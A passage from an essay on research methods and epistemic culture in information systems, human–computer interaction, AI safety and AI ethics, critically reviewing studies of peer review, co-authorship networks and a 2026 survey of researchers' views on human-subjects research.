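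The field gained a serious account of power, which Wynn and Hult think a positivist approach would probably have missed. A survey could have recorded how many accountants disliked the system, but a researcher who assumed that resistance was a fault in the users would not have thought to ask what they stood to lose. The change may also have made the field less cohesive. Researchers in the field describe it as open and collegial but also as an adhocracy, an organisation without a fixed structure, and in such a field it can be hard to say what everyone accepts.

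None of this shows whether research got better or worse, because the two counts sort papers by their assumptions and not by whether their conclusions were correct. The five interpretive articles of the 1980s may have been better on average than the hundreds that followed, since their authors had to persuade sceptical reviewers. They may also have been worse, since hardly anyone had yet been trained to write or review such articles.

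### Human–computer interaction

Human–computer interaction has much the same subject but a different history. It began largely as a branch of computer science, and experimental psychologists, followed by cognitive psychologists, did its first research on users. They worked among computer scientists who doubted the value of "softer" research, so they had to justify their methods with measurements. Wynn and Hult note that American researchers described the user as a "component in the system" they were designing for.

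Steve Harrison, Deborah Tatar and Phoebe Sengers gave a well-known account of how the field developed in *The Three Paradigms of HCI* (2007). Human factors engineers looked for the best fit between a person and a machine, for example by moving a switch that pilots kept hitting by mistake. Cognitive psychologists treated the mind and the computer as two information processors and asked how well information passed between them. Harrison, Tatar and Sengers saw a newer approach emerging in which the meaning of a technology depends on the situation, and people work it out as they go along. Researchers who take this approach often study a few settings closely instead of looking for results that hold everywhere.

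In one such study, at Xerox in the 1980s, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, whose ideas also influenced Agre, filmed pairs of people trying to make copies on a machine with a computerised help system. The system was built on the assumption that users were following a plan, and it inferred their place in the plan from the few things it could detect, such as a pressed button. When users made a mistake it could not detect, it displayed the next instruction. They took this to mean they had done the right thing, and went further wrong. The recordings showed how the trouble arose, while a count of errors would have shown only that people had trouble. Other people could also watch the recordings and check Suchman's interpretation.

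Technical fields were nevertheless slow to accept these methods. Wynn and Hult found that information systems researchers had argued about qualitative methods in the early and mid-1980s, while human–computer interaction researchers were still complaining in 2017 that it was hard to publish such work at CHI, their main conference. Critical theory reached information systems in the late 1980s and human–computer interaction only around 2000.

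The main dispute now is about how to review qualitative papers. Robert Soden, Austin Toombs and Michaelanne Thomas addressed it in *Evaluating Interpretive Research in HCI* (2024), a professional magazine article. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues cite the article as evidence that a field with technical origins often sidelines or misinterprets interpretive methods.

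Whether a reviewer is right to ask for a larger sample depends on what the paper claims. Suppose researchers interview 12 nurses about alarms on hospital monitors. If they conclude that most nurses ignore the alarms, they need a larger sample. But if they describe how the staff of one ward decide which alarms matter, interviewing 300 more nurses from other hospitals would not make the description more accurate. Similarly, agreement between two people who sort the nurses' remarks into categories matters most if the paper then counts the remarks in each category.

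Wynn and Hult attribute much of the difference between information systems and human–computer interaction to where researchers publish. Information systems researchers could choose among several journals, some of them European, and needed only one sympathetic editor. In human–computer interaction, a single conference, CHI, had much more control over reputations. Machine learning also has only a few central conferences. But the comparison involves only two fields, which also differed in their parent disciplines, their countries and their ties to trade unions, so nobody can tell how much the conference mattered by itself. Wynn and Hult's evidence on CHI also comes partly from social media discussions, where people with complaints are more likely to speak up.

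Human–computer interaction has become more varied, and Blackwell lists postcolonial, feminist and Marxist research among its current approaches. He also says that researchers in the field worry about its standing because it has no single theory of measurable human behaviour. Its continued growth shows that a branch of computing can accept several standards and survive. As in information systems, however, the evidence is about which papers reviewers accepted, and no study has tested whether the field's findings became more or less reliable.

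### A field outside peer review

AI safety, the study of how to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm, has departed from ordinary academic practice in another way. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes the field's social organisation and traces its central ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources; longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future; and the study of risks to human survival.

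Ahmed and colleagues examine four activities that hold the community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might read a book about superintelligence in a university club, choose a career with the community's advice, join an AI company and read new research on the community's forums. At each stage the student's moral commitments and beliefs about AI would come from the same people. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that outsiders need to understand how these commitments and beliefs are connected before they can evaluate the community's claims.

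This is good advice about whom to ask for a second opinion, but it doesn't show that any of the claims are false. Physicists also learn what to believe from a small circle of teachers and colleagues. It matters more whether outsiders can test the claims, and they can test only some of them. Anyone can score a forecast that AI will pass a certain examination by a certain date. But there is no held-out test for the claim that a superintelligent system would destroy humanity, so people have to judge it by argument and indirect evidence, which makes a community with shared assumptions more likely to overlook a mistake.

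Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports what researchers gain and lose by working outside universities and journals. The main gain is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. Discussion on the forum LessWrong is quicker and more detailed than conventional publications usually manage. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, and some reviewers have used ChatGPT to do their reviews.

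The field has lost some outside criticism. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of models often rediscover existing methods because they do not engage with mainstream conferences. Joining the Alignment Forum, a more selective site linked to LessWrong, requires the trust of existing members, and a professional job in the field is not enough. A few donors with ties to effective altruism supply much of the money. The largest, Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million on groups in this area since January 2024. It is also the main funder of the publication Transformer, which gives Transformer a reason to be gentle, though its article is fairly critical.

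Some researchers want to restore review without the delay. *An alignment journal coming soon* announces plans for a journal that would pay its reviewers, attribute their reviews and ask them to write summaries of the papers they assess. With named reviews, readers could later see whose judgements had held up. Nobody has yet compared the error rates of work on the forums and papers at conferences, and a post with fifty informed comments may get better scrutiny than a paper with three tired reviewers.

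### Safety and ethics

Another community, AI ethics, works on harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, and draws more on social science and critical theory. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two communities work together. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from the 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Classified by keyword, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics and only 609 mixed the two.

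They then mapped who had written papers with whom, leaving out authors with only one paper. Of the links, 83.1% joined authors of the same category. If people who worked purely on safety or purely on ethics had chosen co-authors at random from the two groups, only about half of the links would have been within the same group. The division is therefore real, but the 83.1% figure is hard to interpret. It is higher than the figures for both safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%), so it can't be an average of the two. Also, 51% of the authors on the map counted as mixed, which does not suggest that most researchers know only one side.

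Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few people. To see how much of this was due to the division, they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors at random and measured again:

| | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths between the fields that pass through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
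| Shortest paths that pass through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs of authors connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The first two rows show that a few prolific authors would keep the map connected however it was divided, as in many co-author networks. The last row is better evidence of a gap between the fields, because about a fifth fewer pairs are within reach of each other than expected from the shuffled labels.

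Co-authorship is also a narrow measure of exchange between the fields, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge. A safety researcher may read ethics papers every week and never write one with an ethics researcher. Roytburg and Miller also do not examine whether papers written across the two fields are better than papers written within one. They recommend joint conferences and shared benchmarks on the assumption that more collaboration would improve research, but they cannot test that assumption with their data.

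### What 93 researchers say

Bo and colleagues asked researchers in AI safety and ethics what they thought of human research. Their definition covers any direct collection of data from people, including surveys and randomised experiments as well as interviews and fieldwork, so someone who favours human research may still be a thorough positivist.

Work on explaining models' decisions shows why research with users matters. Computer scientists developed many explanation methods on the assumption that explanations would help people work with a model. When researchers tested this with real users, they found that explanations could lead people to rely too much on the model and make worse decisions. Testing the methods without users would not have revealed this.

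The survey had 93 respondents, and Bo and colleagues also interviewed 17 researchers at length. Thirty-two respondents worked mainly in technical areas, 26 in sociotechnical ones (such as psychology, human–computer interaction or social science), 25 in governance and 10 in normative work such as philosophy. Respondents rated how often they used various kinds of human research and how much they would use them if they could. The second rating was higher in every area. Sociotechnical researchers gave higher ratings than technical and governance researchers on both questions. Overall, respondents showed no clear preference between quantitative and qualitative methods, but they preferred field studies to laboratory ones.

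The gap between practice and aspiration is weaker evidence than it looks. The practice scale ran from "never" to "always" and the aspiration scale from "definitely not" to "definitely", so the difference between them has no clear meaning. It is also easy to say one would like to do more of something worthwhile. The survey had no questions about what respondents would give up to make time for it, or whether they also wished they could run more benchmarks.

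Another part of the survey described four risks and asked how useful several methods would be for each. Some methods involved people, such as tracking programmers' skills over several years, and others did not, such as an automated benchmark. Bo and colleagues estimated how much higher respondents rated the human methods, on a five-point scale. For sociotechnical researchers the starting figure was 0.74. It was 0.32 lower for technical researchers and 0.24 lower for governance researchers, though the governance difference could be due to chance. It also fell by 0.38 for a less serious risk and by 0.33 for a future one. If the starting figure refers to a serious present risk, as these adjustments imply, the estimates add up as follows:

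| Risk | Sociotechnical | Governance | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions (serious, present) | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Human extinction (serious, future) | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Loss of programming skills (less serious, present) | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Loss of minority languages (less serious, future) | 0.03 | −0.21 | −0.29 |

Technical researchers were less enthusiastic than sociotechnical ones, but they still rated human methods above the alternatives for a serious present problem. The differences between rows are less certain. Each row covers one risk with its own list of methods, so respondents may have been reacting to a particular suggested method rather than to how serious or distant the risk was.

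Respondents also rated how much various obstacles had kept them from doing human research, from 0 for no effect to 4 for a large one. Lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, while doubts about whether human studies are useful or robust averaged only 1.2. Technical and sociotechnical researchers both rated such doubts at 1.1, but technical researchers rated not knowing how to carry out a study at 1.9, compared with 0.87 for sociotechnical researchers. This is encouraging for anyone who wants technical researchers to use other methods, because it is easier to teach them how to run a human study than to persuade them that such studies are worthwhile.

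One researcher interviewed had to abandon a study estimated to cost $300,000 after losing a grant, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. These are extreme figures from two people, and a modest interview study would cost far less than $300,000. The difference in time is also large. One interviewee described a colleague who was running big studies with human subjects and wanted to go back to benchmarks, where a few months' work gives a good result.

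Some obstacles are social. One doctoral student's supervisor wanted only better benchmark scores, so the student made the work look like ordinary AI research and fitted other interests in around it. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research". Career worries averaged only 0.93, so they may be severe for a few people and slight for most.

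The sample makes the agreement look broader than it probably is. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring these communities together. A technical researcher who thinks interviews are worthless has little reason to attend or to answer an unpaid survey about them. Only seven respondents worked in industry, which builds the leading models, and over 90% worked in North America or Europe. Bo and colleagues suggest that the true difference between technical and sociotechnical researchers is larger than the one they measured, which is plausible. By the same reasoning, support for human research is probably lower than the survey found, and doubts about its methods are probably more common.

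Some of those doubts come from people who support human research. A governance researcher called existing experiments on how people interact with AI "really methodologically poorly designed", and a sociotechnical researcher said some human studies do not answer their own research questions. One technical interviewee thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. The survey collected opinions about various methods and did not assess any studies, so it cannot show whether these complaints are fair.

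Bo and colleagues have all done human research, but they do not want conferences to require it of everyone. They warn against "human-washing", in which researchers add a few participants to make a paper look well grounded. A technical team with no training in interviews could satisfy such a rule in an afternoon by asking ten colleagues whether they liked a system. The rule would produce more human studies of lower average quality, so it would look like a success to anyone who only counted papers.
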